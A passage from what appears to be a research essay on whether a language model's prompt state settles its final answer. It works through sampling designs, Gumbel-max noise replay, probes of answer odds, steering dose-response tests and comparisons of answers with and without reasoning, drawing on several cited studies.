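| Where the randomness matters | Both sampled | Only the trace sampled | Only the answer sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
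| In the trace | 70/30 | 70/30 | 100/0 or 0/100, depending on the trace |
| In the answer | 70/30 | 100/0 | 70/30 |
| In both | 70/30 | 60/40 | 95/5 or 32.5/67.5, depending on the trace |

If the runs still disagree when only the trace is sampled, they had diverged before the answer began. If the disagreement disappears, the traces had left both answers possible in much the same way, and sampling the answer token produced it. That would count against the view that reasoning settles the answer.

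The mixed row shows why the middle condition doesn't directly measure how much of the spread comes from the trace. Taking the top-scoring answer turns a 95 percent chance into certainty and a 32.5 percent chance into zero, so A's share drops from 70 to 60 percent. Sampling several answers from each of many traces avoids this rounding and gives the variance split from the previous section.

For the fixed trace, reusing a few dozen sampled traces is better than using only the temperature-zero trace. In the branching example, the temperature-zero trace is among the 40 percent that lead to A, so it can't show what happens in the others.

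The design does not distinguish between kinds of random draw inside the trace. A slip, an arbitrary opening and a real difference in reasoning all belong in the table's first row. The boundary between trace and answer can also mislead, because reasoning models often state their conclusion just before the closing marker. If the model picks A or B at random in the sentence "so the answer is A", the design attributes that choice to the trace, even though the reasoning did not influence it. The experimenter can switch earlier, sampling the first part of the trace and decoding the rest greedily. The branching problem then returns, because the greedy continuation may not reach the answer that most continuations would.

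### Rewording the prompt and reordering the options

Another approach keeps the sampling the same and changes the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. If ten wordings of one question all give A about 70 percent of the time, the split seems to come from the question rather than its wording. If A's share ranges from 40 to 95 percent, it depends heavily on the wording, which partly produced the original 70/30 split.

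Some variation between wordings is sampling error. If each wording were run 100 times and the true share were 70 percent for all of them, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so a range from 62 to 78 percent across ten wordings would not be unusual.

Reordering the options separates a preference for an answer from a preference for a position. If A gets 70 percent when listed first and 30 percent when listed second, the model picks the first option 70 percent of the time, whatever it is, and has no preference between A and B. Foster's game, in which Gemma 4 always picked the first-listed action, is the extreme case of this. If A gets 70 percent in both orders, position makes no difference. In a mixed case, A might get 90 percent when listed first (odds of 9 to 1) and 50 percent when listed second (1 to 1). If being listed first multiplies A's odds by some factor and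 being listed second divides them by the same factor, that factor is 3, and the underlying preference for A is also 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

These tests can show that a supposed settled answer isn't an answer to the question. A model that had worked out that A was correct shouldn't switch to mostly answering B because the list was reversed. But the tests can't show what happens within one prompt. Each new wording produces a new prompt state, and under all three accounts that state can have a different favourite or different odds. A supporter of settled answers can say that the model settled on A under one wording and on B under the other, with slips in both. Even if ten versions of the prompt each produced the same answer 70 percent of the time, that would fit a stable slip rate as well as a stable distribution.

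*ReasonBENCH* reports a loosely related result. Improving the prompts and the software that reads the answers raised average scores for every strategy tested but barely changed the variation between runs. The improvements evidently fixed mistakes that recurred in every run. These are again benchmark totals, and answers to a single prompt could behave differently.

### Replaying the same random numbers

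In all the tests so far, each new condition uses new random numbers. If run 12 answers B on the original prompt and A on a reworded one, either the rewording or the new random numbers could have caused the change. The natural fix is to reuse run 12's random numbers and change only the prompt.

To do this, the software needs a way of attaching randomness to tokens. In Gumbel-max sampling, it draws a separate random number g_v for every token v in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the largest total:

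next token = the v with the largest z_v + g_v

At temperature T, the score is z_v/T. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, and each is g = −ln(−ln u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Adding this noise to the scores and taking the highest total selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) includes the short proof. The probability that token w's total falls below some value x is exp(−exp(z_w − x)). For token v to win with a total of x, its own total must be x and all the others must be lower. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second gives exp(z_v − x) · exp(−Z · exp(−x)), where Z is the sum of exp(z_w) over all tokens. Integrating over x gives exp(z_v)/Z, the softmax probability.

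In the earlier refund example, the scores were 2.5 for looking up the order and 1.35 for escalating the case. Suppose the noise in one run is 0.2 for the first and 1.6 for the second, and too low to matter for the other options. The totals are 2.7 and 2.95, so the agent escalates. Now suppose a changed prompt raises the score for looking up the order to 3.0. With the same noise, its total is 3.2, so in this run the changed prompt causes the agent to look up the order instead.

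The method is easy to implement. According to Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already works this way, so running two conditions from the same random seed is enough. If someone edits the middle of a response, the software has to restore the state of the random number generator at each later step. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the method to agents, replaying the stored noise under a different instruction to see what the agent would have done.

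Replaying is possible even when nobody stored the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw a set of noise values that would have produced the observed text, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays such recovered noise under a modified prompt. But many sets of values fit any one text, so each recovery gives only one of the possible replays.

Replaying the noise makes comparisons between prompts more precise. As Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out, it affects only how the outputs are paired, not the answer distribution under either prompt. Suppose one token decides the answer and a new prompt moves the split between answers A and B from 70/30 to 80/20. With fresh noise, 38 percent of the pairs would disagree, although A's share has risen by only ten points. With replayed noise, exactly 10 percent would disagree, all changing from B to A. The variance of the measured difference falls from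 0.37 to 0.09 per pair, so about a quarter as many runs give the same precision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75 percent fewer samples when comparing models on standard benchmarks. In steering experiments, replay would remove much of the resampling noise from the flip rates, at least where outputs are short.

### Limits of a replay

The result of a replay depends on the sampling method, which is the first difficulty with taking it to show what run 12 would have done and so something that was already true of run 12. The method in the first section, which picks the token whose share of an interval contains a random number, gives the same probabilities as Gumbel-max, but a replay can produce a different result under each method.

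Suppose a prompt gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a changed prompt makes them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. C's probability stays the same. The table shows how many of the runs that answered C would switch to A in a replay.

| Sampling method | C runs that switch to A | All runs that change answer |
|---|---|---|
| One random number, tokens in the order A, B, C | 0% | 10% |
| Gumbel-max | 9% | 13% |
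| One random number, tokens in the order A, C, B | 33% | 20% |

All three methods produce identical answer counts under both prompts, so no number of ordinary runs could show which one the software used. This is the same non-identifiability problem as before, now at the lower level of the software's method.

Two arguments favor Gumbel-max. Chatzi and colleagues note that it has counterfactual stability, meaning that the replay keeps the original token unless another token's probability has risen relative to that token's. Ravfogel and colleagues add that, among samplers that add independent noise from the same distribution to every score and take the maximum, only those using Gumbel noise give softmax probabilities when there are more than two options. Neither argument makes the replay a fact about the model. An experimenter who knows which sampler the software used can say correctly what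 that software would have done. But the same model with the same prompt state would have produced something else under another sampler, so the prompt state can't have settled the result.

The second difficulty is that a replayed text can diverge from the original. Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short story about a captain, with either a happy or a sad ending. In the original, Captain Lyra reaches a golden island, the treasure fades away and she ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and replayed the same random numbers. The new story matched the old one almost word for word until the captain sighted the island, then diverged and ended with her reunited with a lost love. If the ending counts as the answer, changing the name changed the answer from sad to happy, even though the random numbers stayed the same.

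In a larger test on 2,000 questions, replayed text did stay closer to the original than freshly sampled text. But once two texts differ, the noise for the 200th token is combined with different scores in each, and one extra word shifts everything after it by one place. Ravfogel and colleagues used continuations of at most 25 tokens and still found that small differences accumulated quickly. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so for most of its length a replay may be little closer to the original than a fresh run.

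This means we can't test for a slip by replaying a run's noise under a slightly different prompt and seeing whether the slip recurs. If an unlucky draw at token 400 made the original run end in B, but the two texts diverged at token 50, that draw falls on a different word in the replay, where it may do no harm. The replay would then end in A, just as it might if the new prompt had changed the model's odds or led it to reason differently.

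## What the model's state before the reasoning holds

Researchers read the prompt state with probes or change it by steering, because answer counts can't show what it contains. When a prompt's runs split 70/30 between answers A and B, the state might encode only A, or both answers and their odds. If it encodes the odds, the distribution is settled in the represented sense.

As the restricted-file example showed, a probe on this state can't predict which runs of a prompt will end in B. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) likewise point out that no classifier can predict correctness perfectly when the temperature is above zero. Any success such a probe has must come from differences between prompts.

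### The highest AUC a probe can reach

Suppose a test runs each prompt once. Half the prompts yield "yes" with probability q, where q is above 0.5, and the other half with probability 1 − q. A probe that reads these probabilities perfectly gives a high score to every prompt that leans towards "yes" and a low score to every prompt that leans towards "no".

The AUC is the chance that a random "yes" run scores higher than a random "no" run, with a tie counting as half. A random "yes" run comes from a yes-leaning prompt with probability q, and a random "no" run comes from a no-leaning prompt with probability q. The chance of both is q², and in that case the "yes" run scores higher. With probability 2q(1 − q), both runs come from prompts that lean the same way, and they tie. So

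AUC = q² + ½ · 2q(1 − q) = q

An AUC of 0.90 is therefore the best possible result if every prompt splits 90/10. An AUC of 0.99 requires nearly one-sided odds on a typical prompt, and with such odds the two accounts are almost the same. Most of the AUCs Cox and colleagues report for anachronisms and social acceptability are above 0.99. The lowest tool-call AUC from Esakkiraja and colleagues, between 0.90 and 0.95, is compatible with mixed odds.

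A score below 1 can also come from a poor probe on prompts that give the same answer every time. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to run each prompt many times and calculate the ceiling from the measured rates. If the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, for example, the ceiling is 5/6, so no probe could score higher than about 0.83.

A very high AUC doesn't rule out a few mixed prompts either. Suppose 95 percent of the prompts each get the same answer every time, half of them "yes" and half "no", and the other 5 percent split 70/30 in either direction. The highest possible AUC is then about 0.999. The mixed prompts barely affect the score, even though they are the ones an account of spread has to explain.

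Sampling creates the ceiling, so studies that use greedy decoding avoid it, but they don't show how answers vary across samples. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models explain their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions and write stories about an animal. Small neural networks trained on the prompt state predicted the chosen option and animal better than chance. This is evidence that the state holds information about an answer many tokens away. But each prompt had only one outcome, so the study can't show whether the state also held the odds of the other options or animals.

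### Probes trained on success rates

Training the probe on measured rates is more direct. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, had models repeatedly answer problems from a school mathematics competition and recorded the share of correct answers for each problem. They then fitted a linear probe to predict that share from the activations at one of the last few tokens before the response. Two small Qwen maths models answered each problem 50 times, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered it five times at each of three reasoning levels.

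For comparison, they fitted a second predictor that used only the words of the problem, giving more weight to distinctive ones. The table shows the rank correlation between each predictor's predictions and the measured success rate. A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put the problems in the same order as the measured success rates, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | Probe on activations | Words only |
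|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The probe does better than the words in every row, so the activations hold some information about the odds of success that a simple reading of the text misses. We would expect the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 if longer reasoning played a larger part in settling the answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret it similarly, as a sign that the model's success becomes harder to predict from the prompt state when the model computes more afterwards.

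But five runs are a poor measure of a rate. If the true success rate is 70 percent, the standard error is about 20 points with five runs and 6.5 with 50. This noise limits even a perfect probe. Let V be the variance of the true rates across problems, N the average of p(1 − p), and K the number of runs per problem. The highest possible ordinary correlation with the measured rates is

√(V / (V + N/K))

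If the true rates average 60 percent with a standard deviation of 30 points, the limit is 0.87 with five runs and 0.98 with 50. GPT-OSS-20B's majority-of-five accuracy on these problems rose from 60 percent at low reasoning to 84 percent at high. If the true rates averaged 84 percent, the limit with five runs would be 0.82 for a standard deviation of 20 points and only 0.54 for 10 points. Rank correlations behave much the same. So noise could account for the whole fall or very little of it, depending on how widely the true rates vary.

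Other results from the same study also make a general decline doubtful. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the majority of GPT-OSS-20B's five answers would be right. Averaged over three maths benchmarks, the AUC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high. On the largest benchmark, which has 5,000 test problems, it stayed at about 0.85 throughout. Most of the fall came from a set of 30 problems, and the model missed just two of these at high reasoning. On the competition problems in the table, though, the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

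The odds of success also don't determine the odds of each answer. A success rate of 70 percent doesn't identify the right answer or show whether the other 30 percent of samples share one wrong answer or are split among twenty. The state could encode a problem's difficulty without encoding any answer to it. Probes on the same activations predicted how hard students found each problem, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, much better than they predicted the models' own success. All these results are therefore compatible with the settled-answer view, on which the state encodes answer A and the question's difficulty, and harder questions lead to more slips.

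### Predicting a right answer from the question

Several studies predict whether a single answer will be right, which is easier than predicting a rate. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at temperature zero. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of trivia questions it answered correctly and at the end of those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. That direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where it did better than the model's own stated confidence and predictors trained on a separate model's representation of the text.

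The direction that works for trivia failed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. But probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for the two Qwen maths models, so the prompt state does hold some information about success on such problems, along a different direction.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, looked for the forecast slightly later, on a set of competition maths problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.84. Some of that accuracy may come from telling easy problems from hard ones, since half the problems were easy and half were hard. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models David tested, solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones. A probe that only distinguished the two groups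 would reach an AUC of about 0.77 on that model. Within the two groups, David's probe scored 0.77 and 0.72.

David also stopped every response at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Some of the failures were probably answers that Qwen3-8B had not finished, so predicting them partly means predicting length. The study reports no probe at zero tokens, so we can't tell whether the first four tokens added any information to the model's state at the end of the prompt.

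### Probes for disagreement

Answer entropy measures how divided the answers are, so it is more relevant to spread than correctness is. For free-form answers, researchers usually group the samples by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, which is called semantic entropy.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers per question from five Qwen2.5 models at a temperature of 0.8. The questions came from three factual and three maths question sets. They labelled a question "inconsistent" if its semantic entropy was above the median for that model and question set. They trained a probe at each of 21 depths in the model to predict this label from the last prompt token.

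At its best layer, the probe reached an average AUC of 0.88 on factual questions and 0.79 on maths. These averages are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of 21 layers favours layers that scored well by chance, and each AUC was computed on at most 100 questions. Ghosh and colleagues also compared the probe with a predictor that used only the words of the question. In all 24 combinations they report, the probe did better than this predictor at one or more layers, but they had excluded any combination where it didn't.

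In a stricter comparison, at the first layer where the probe became informative, it failed to beat the words in 12 of the 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. The early signal on factual questions may therefore reflect only the topic. The clearest evidence of a signal beyond the topic came from grade-school maths, where the probe beat the words in all four combinations, though its AUCs were modest (0.66 to 0.72, against 0.50 to 0.63 for the words).

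The prompt state often holds some information about how much the answers will disagree. It's less clear that it holds the possible answers and their probabilities. A 70/30 split in favour of A has the same entropy as a 70/30 split in favour of B, so even a perfect entropy probe could not distinguish them. Entropy also differs from correctness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples has zero entropy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) trains one probe for entropy and another for correctness, both on the last token before generation, and combines them into a single risk score. Even together, the two probes would not show which answers the model is choosing between.

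### A probe for the whole distribution

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, trained a linear probe to predict a model's full answer distribution from its activations at each token. They used one response by Llama-3.2 3B Instruct to each of ten algebra word problems, and estimated the distribution at every token by resampling.

They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If o(a) is the measured probability of answer a and p(a) the predicted one, it is

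KL = Σ_a o(a) · log(o(a)/p(a))

The probe's loss is zero when its predicted distribution matches the true one. Its lowest loss on held-out tokens was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer and 1.53 for giving every answer the same probability. For scale, predicting 88/12 when the true split is 70/30 gives a loss of about 0.11 in natural logarithms.

The text written so far could explain this result, since a reader can guess where a half-finished solution is going. To test this, Zur and colleagues fed the same text to a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, and trained a probe on its activations to predict Llama's answers. The probe's loss was 0.19. They conclude that Llama's activations may carry information about its upcoming answer that the text does not.

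The difference between 0.11 and 0.19 is suggestive, but Gemma is a smaller model and may represent the algebra less well. The held-out tokens also appear to come from the same ten responses as the training tokens. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations and similar answer distributions, so a probe could do well by identifying which part of which response a token comes from. New problems would be a harder test. The probed states also come after some tokens of the trace have been sampled, so the result doesn't establish that the odds were readable in the prompt state.

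### The runner-up test

All these probe results are compatible with the settled-answer view, because a probe could predict both success and disagreement from a state that holds one answer and a measure of difficulty. Questions with several options offer a better test. Suppose the answers to one question split 70/20/7/3 over options A, B, C and D. If the state encodes these odds, a probe should predict that B is the runner-up and that it takes about two-thirds of the minority answers. The probe should not be able to identify the runner-up if the state encodes only A and errors fall randomly among the other options.

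The test should leave out the favourite, since all accounts expect a probe to find it. For every other answer b, the quantity to predict is its share of the remaining probability:

r(b) = p(b) / (1 − p(A))

Here r is 0.67 for B, 0.23 for C and 0.10 for D. An experimenter would measure these shares on many prompts, train the probe on some of the prompts and compare its predictions with the measured shares on the rest. This takes a lot of sampling. Of 200 runs on this question, only about 60 end in a minority answer, so the 95 percent margin on B's share is about 12 points.

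A text-only baseline also matters here, because some wrong options are obviously tempting. A probe trained on another model's activations might pick them out just as well. A probe of this model is evidence about the model's own odds only if it beats both baselines.

Even then, success would refute only the version of the settled-answer view in which slips have no structure. If a model often fails to carry a digit, the question determines which wrong total that slip produces, and a probe could learn the pattern. Intervening on the state can distinguish such slips from stored odds. If the state holds odds for all four options, weakening the part that encodes A should shift most of the lost probability to B, and B, C and D should keep their relative odds. A failure to carry a digit would happen later, during the written working, so there is no particular reason to expect that weakening A in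 the prompt state would make that wrong total more common.

### Several candidates at once

The closest thing to this intervention is a 2025 Anthropic study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, the researchers found active features (patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning) for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit".

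Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" but kept the feature for the rhyme, the model ended the line with its next choice, "habit". When they suppressed the rhyme feature, it ended with "jaguar". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the researchers could also make the model end the line with a word that didn't fit, such as "green", by injecting it.

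This is good evidence that a state can hold a preferred candidate and a second choice at the same time, but it doesn't yet show that the state holds a probability for each. Nobody compared the strengths of the two features with how often sampled lines ended in each word, and the original line came from greedy decoding. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. A model can also pick a rhyme without any intermediate reasoning, unlike the answer to a hard question.

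Later work found similar effects in open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and changed the rhyme in all of them, though less reliably in a few that already rhymed poorly.

However, finding a candidate in the state does not show that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, the probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other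 models, which kept using the last word of the line to determine the rhyme.

The prompt state includes the activations at every prompt token, and the model can attend to all of them as it writes. A test at the last prompt token alone can therefore mislead. A probe may find an answer at that token that doesn't affect the outcome. Steering at that token may also fail even though the prompt has settled the answer, because the model gets the answer from activations at other tokens.

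### The dose-response test

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector that favours B at the last prompt token only, then lets the model write without further steering. The experimenter samples the same prompt many times at each of several strengths. If the state encodes odds, a slightly stronger push should make B slightly more likely. In the simplest case, the log-odds of A change in a straight line with the strength s:

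log(p/(1 − p)) = L₀ − b·s

Here L₀ is the log-odds without steering, about 0.85 for a 70/30 split, and b measures how effective the vector is. If the state instead stores a single answer and slips happen at a fixed rate, weak steering should leave the split unchanged. Once steering is strong enough to replace A with B as the stored answer, the split should jump from 70/30 to 30/70.

The table shows A's share in both cases, with b = 0.5 and the jump between strengths 2 and 3. The last column averages A's share over many prompts that each jump, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 4.

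| Strength | One prompt, settled odds | One prompt, settled answer | Average of many prompts, settled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 59% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 46% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 34% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 24% | 30% | 30% |

The average declines smoothly although no single prompt does. With other thresholds the match can be exact. Suppose the model never slips, and the thresholds follow a logistic distribution with centre θ and width τ. The share of prompts that still answer A at strength s is then

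1 / (1 + exp((s − θ)/τ))

A single prompt whose log-odds fall linearly gives the same curve. A smooth average can't show that the odds on any prompt changed smoothly, so the test has to plot each prompt separately. With 200 runs at each strength, the margin of error on a share near 70 percent is about six points, which is small enough to tell the two single-prompt columns apart.

A smooth curve on individual prompts would not completely rule out a settled answer, because weakening A might make slips more common and so gradually reduce A's share. But a state that holds a graded preference, whose strength sets how often each answer appears, is very close to a state that holds odds. This explanation therefore removes most of what distinguishes the settled-answer view. A sharp jump on individual prompts, from 70/30 to 30/70 with nothing in between, would be harder to explain on the view that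 the state holds odds.

### What steering studies have measured so far

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards or away from a psychopathic or nihilistic persona at many strengths, and asked it whether it would make statements typical of that persona. Over a moderate range, the log-odds of the persona's answer changed roughly linearly with steering strength. A simple formula based on this pattern predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

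The formula describes averages over many questions, so although the result resembles the settled-odds column, it doesn't show what happens on each question. Bigelow and colleagues note that the formula fits the averages better than the raw data. The model also answered "yes" or "no" immediately, without a reasoning trace. The researchers read the probabilities of those two tokens directly, and a small change in activations normally causes a small change in the next token's probability. We would have more reason to doubt that the response stays smooth if thousands of tokens of reasoning came between the change in activations and the answer.

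Maar and colleagues come closest to the design of the test. They steered at a single token and sampled each rhyming prompt 50 times. For question answering, they used pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and steered at a token at the end of the question, such as the question mark. This changed which noun the models gave, and also changed the article before it from "an" to "a" when the new noun began with a consonant. Steering the prompt state can therefore affect both the answer and the text leading up to it.

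They tested only one steering strength, though, 1.5 times the average difference between the two groups of prompts, so there is no curve to examine. Their materials would suit the full test well. For each pair of nouns, they wrote seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, and these are the prompts most likely to give mixed odds without steering. Repeating the experiment at ten strengths, with a few hundred samples per question, would give a separate curve for each question. The answers were short, so a version for reasoning models would need questions that require a reasoning trace.

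It is less clear whether such steering works through the intermediate text. Maar and colleagues took second lines written under steering, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the last word again. It chose the new rhyme about as often as it had chosen the original rhyme in lines written without steering. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* kept the first line and removed the steering, and the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. Both results can hold because the first line favours the original rhyme. The words written under steering make the new rhyme more likely, but often not by enough to outweigh the rest of the prompt.

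### Steering before and after a fork

Zur and colleagues also steered Llama-3.2 3B while it reasoned. In one problem, selling a book for 27.50 gives a 10 percent profit, and the question asks for the profit or loss at 25.75. The right answer is a 3 percent profit, but the model's response ended in a 3 percent loss. Resampling showed that the odds of the right answer dropped sharply at token 114, where the model wrote "loss".

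Zur and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between responses that ended in the right answer and responses that did not. They started steering at each token in turn, sampled ten continuations, and subtracted the rate of right answers without steering from the rate with it. Steering worked fairly well when it started before token 114 and hardly at all afterwards. Across four problems, its success correlated with the unsteered probability of the target answer, with an average correlation of 0.64 when both were on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that a model is easiest to steer before it has committed to an answer.

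The pattern fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if steering were equally strong throughout. If steering always added 1.5 to the log-odds of the target answer, an answer that started at 40 percent would rise to 75 percent, while one that started at 1 percent would rise only to about 4 percent. Steering would then seem to fail after the fork only because the target answer had already become unlikely. Plotting the results as log-odds would show whether steering itself became weaker, though with only ten continuations per token, the estimates near zero would be very rough.

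This also doesn't test the prompt state. Zur and colleagues add the vector at every token generated after the starting point, so even a run steered from the beginning is steered all the way to the answer. In this problem, the vector came from around token 200, near the end of the response, where the text probably already contained the answer. The vector may therefore push the model to write a particular option instead of changing how it approaches the problem. The ten problems used for the probe and the four used for steering are also too few to show how common such forks are.

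## Whether the reasoning draws from a fixed distribution or changes it

Even if the prompt state holds the odds of each answer, the reasoning may still change them. In the governing sense of the settled-distribution claim, the reasoning leaves the odds unchanged. The trace then adds only randomness, and the model answers A in 70 percent of runs and B in the rest, whatever arguments the trace contains.

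### Answers with and without reasoning

The basic test compares two answer distributions for the same prompt, one from ordinary runs and one from runs where the model must answer without reasoning. The two distributions need not match, so a match would be informative.

Suppose ordinary runs split 70/30 between A and B. The table gives three invented results for immediate answers.

| Immediate answers (A/B) | After reasoning (A/B) | Simplest reading |
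|---|---|---|
| 98/2 | 70/30 | The prompt favours A, and some traces slip |
| 70/30 | 70/30 | The prompt sets the odds, and the trace only draws |
| 40/60 | 70/30 | The reasoning moves the odds towards A |

None of these readings is certain. The first row could arise because skipping the trace removes the places where a slip can happen, or because the reasoning finds a good objection to A in 30 percent of traces. In the second row, the reasoning might push some traces towards A and others towards B by amounts that cancel. That could easily happen on one prompt, but it is unlikely on fifty prompts with different splits.

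The distributions with and without reasoning have to be compared on each prompt separately, because an average can hide changes. If reasoning lowers answer A's share from 80 to 60 percent on one prompt and raises it from 40 to 60 percent on another, the average stays at 60. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can read the probabilities of the immediate answers from the token probabilities, so only the runs with reasoning need sampling. About 320 runs give a five-point margin of error on a share near 70 percent. Both distributions should use a temperature of 1 and no top-k or top-p rule, because a lower temperature can sharpen the distribution by different amounts for a single draw and a long trace.

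In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 500 exam questions with up to ten options each. They ended the reasoning at a chosen point and took the highest-scoring answer letter. Accuracy was 50.4 percent with no reasoning, 60.0 percent at a limit of 512 tokens, 70.8 percent at 2,048 and 76.8 percent for complete traces.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with a trace that only draws from a fixed distribution. Without reasoning, the model's top answer was right on 252 questions and wrong on 248. When the top answer is wrong, the right one can have a probability of at most one half. So even if the right answer had a probability of one on the first 252 questions and one half on all the others, drawing from those probabilities would give 376 right answers on average. The complete traces gave 384. For this model and these questions, the governing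 claim is false as a general rule, though it could still hold on individual prompts.

Stronger models can answer more questions correctly without a reasoning trace. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no reasoning tokens, correctly answered 89 percent of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 77 percent of a set of competition maths problems. It solved only 31 percent of sudoku puzzles and 15 percent of KenKen, a related number puzzle. These scores come from single answers to many questions, so they don't show how the model's answers to any one prompt are distributed. They suggest that on many questions that look hard, a frontier model's immediate answers and its reasoned ones would both be nearly unanimous, and comparing them would reveal little. The test therefore needs prompts on which the sampled answers of the model being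 tested still vary.

### Two problems with the baseline

To get an immediate answer from Astra without reasoning, the testers used a system prompt that put it in an "immediate-recall mode" and ruled out planning, checking and scratch work. This prompt differs from the one that begins an ordinary run, so the odds of each answer may differ too.

When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and put an early usable answer first, its accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7 to 63.5 percent. When they paired the same reasoning text with the ordinary prompt, 3.1 points of the 3.8-point gain remained, so most of the gain came from a change in what the model wrote.

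A less intrusive method keeps the ordinary prompt and closes the reasoning block immediately, so the prompt state doesn't change. But an empty trace is unusual text, and the model may respond to it by guessing. An experimenter could use both methods and distrust the baseline wherever their results differ.

The other problem is that extra text can change the odds of each answer without containing any reasoning. The Astra testers added a string of counting numbers to the prompt. With 500 numbers, accuracy on the competition maths problems rose by 12.4 points, presumably because the additional tokens let the model do more computation. With only ten, accuracy on a numerical test about scheming fell by 14.2 points. So a difference between immediate and reasoned answers doesn't show that the content of the trace caused it.

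As a control, Carlon and colleagues replaced the reasoning traces of Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b with text of the same length, using shuffled tokens, random tokens, or reasoning about a different question. All three replacements lowered accuracy. Reasoning about a different question lowered it most, by 17.8 and 18.1 points for the two models. If the trace only supplied computing time or randomness, coherent text about the wrong question shouldn't lower accuracy more than shuffled or random tokens do.

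### Seven models reading one another's traces

Another way to separate the effect of the text from that of the model is to have one model read what another wrote. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with seven open-weight reasoning models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, using questions on which people disagree. In two of the three question sets, MNLI and SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, αNLI, it picks the better of two hypotheses about a pair of observations. A hundred people had labelled each question, so the researchers could compare the model's distribution of answers with the human one.

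The researchers took the model's distribution from the probabilities of the first token of its answer. They measured accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and human distributions, which is related to the KL divergence and is zero when the two match. They also measured how well the model's ranking of the options agreed with the human ranking.

Reading their own traces affected the models' accuracy unevenly. On MNLI, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 43.7 to 67.2 percent, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 70.5 to 61.4 percent. Divergence from the human labels fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and question set.

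Chen and colleagues then gave every model the traces of every other, which makes 49 pairings per question set. An analysis of variance splits the differences between pairings into a share due to the source of the trace, a share due to the reading model and a remainder. After the complete trace, the shares on MNLI were:

| Measure | Source of the trace | Reading model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% |
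| Divergence from human labels | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| Agreement with the human ranking | 13.1% | 71.1% |

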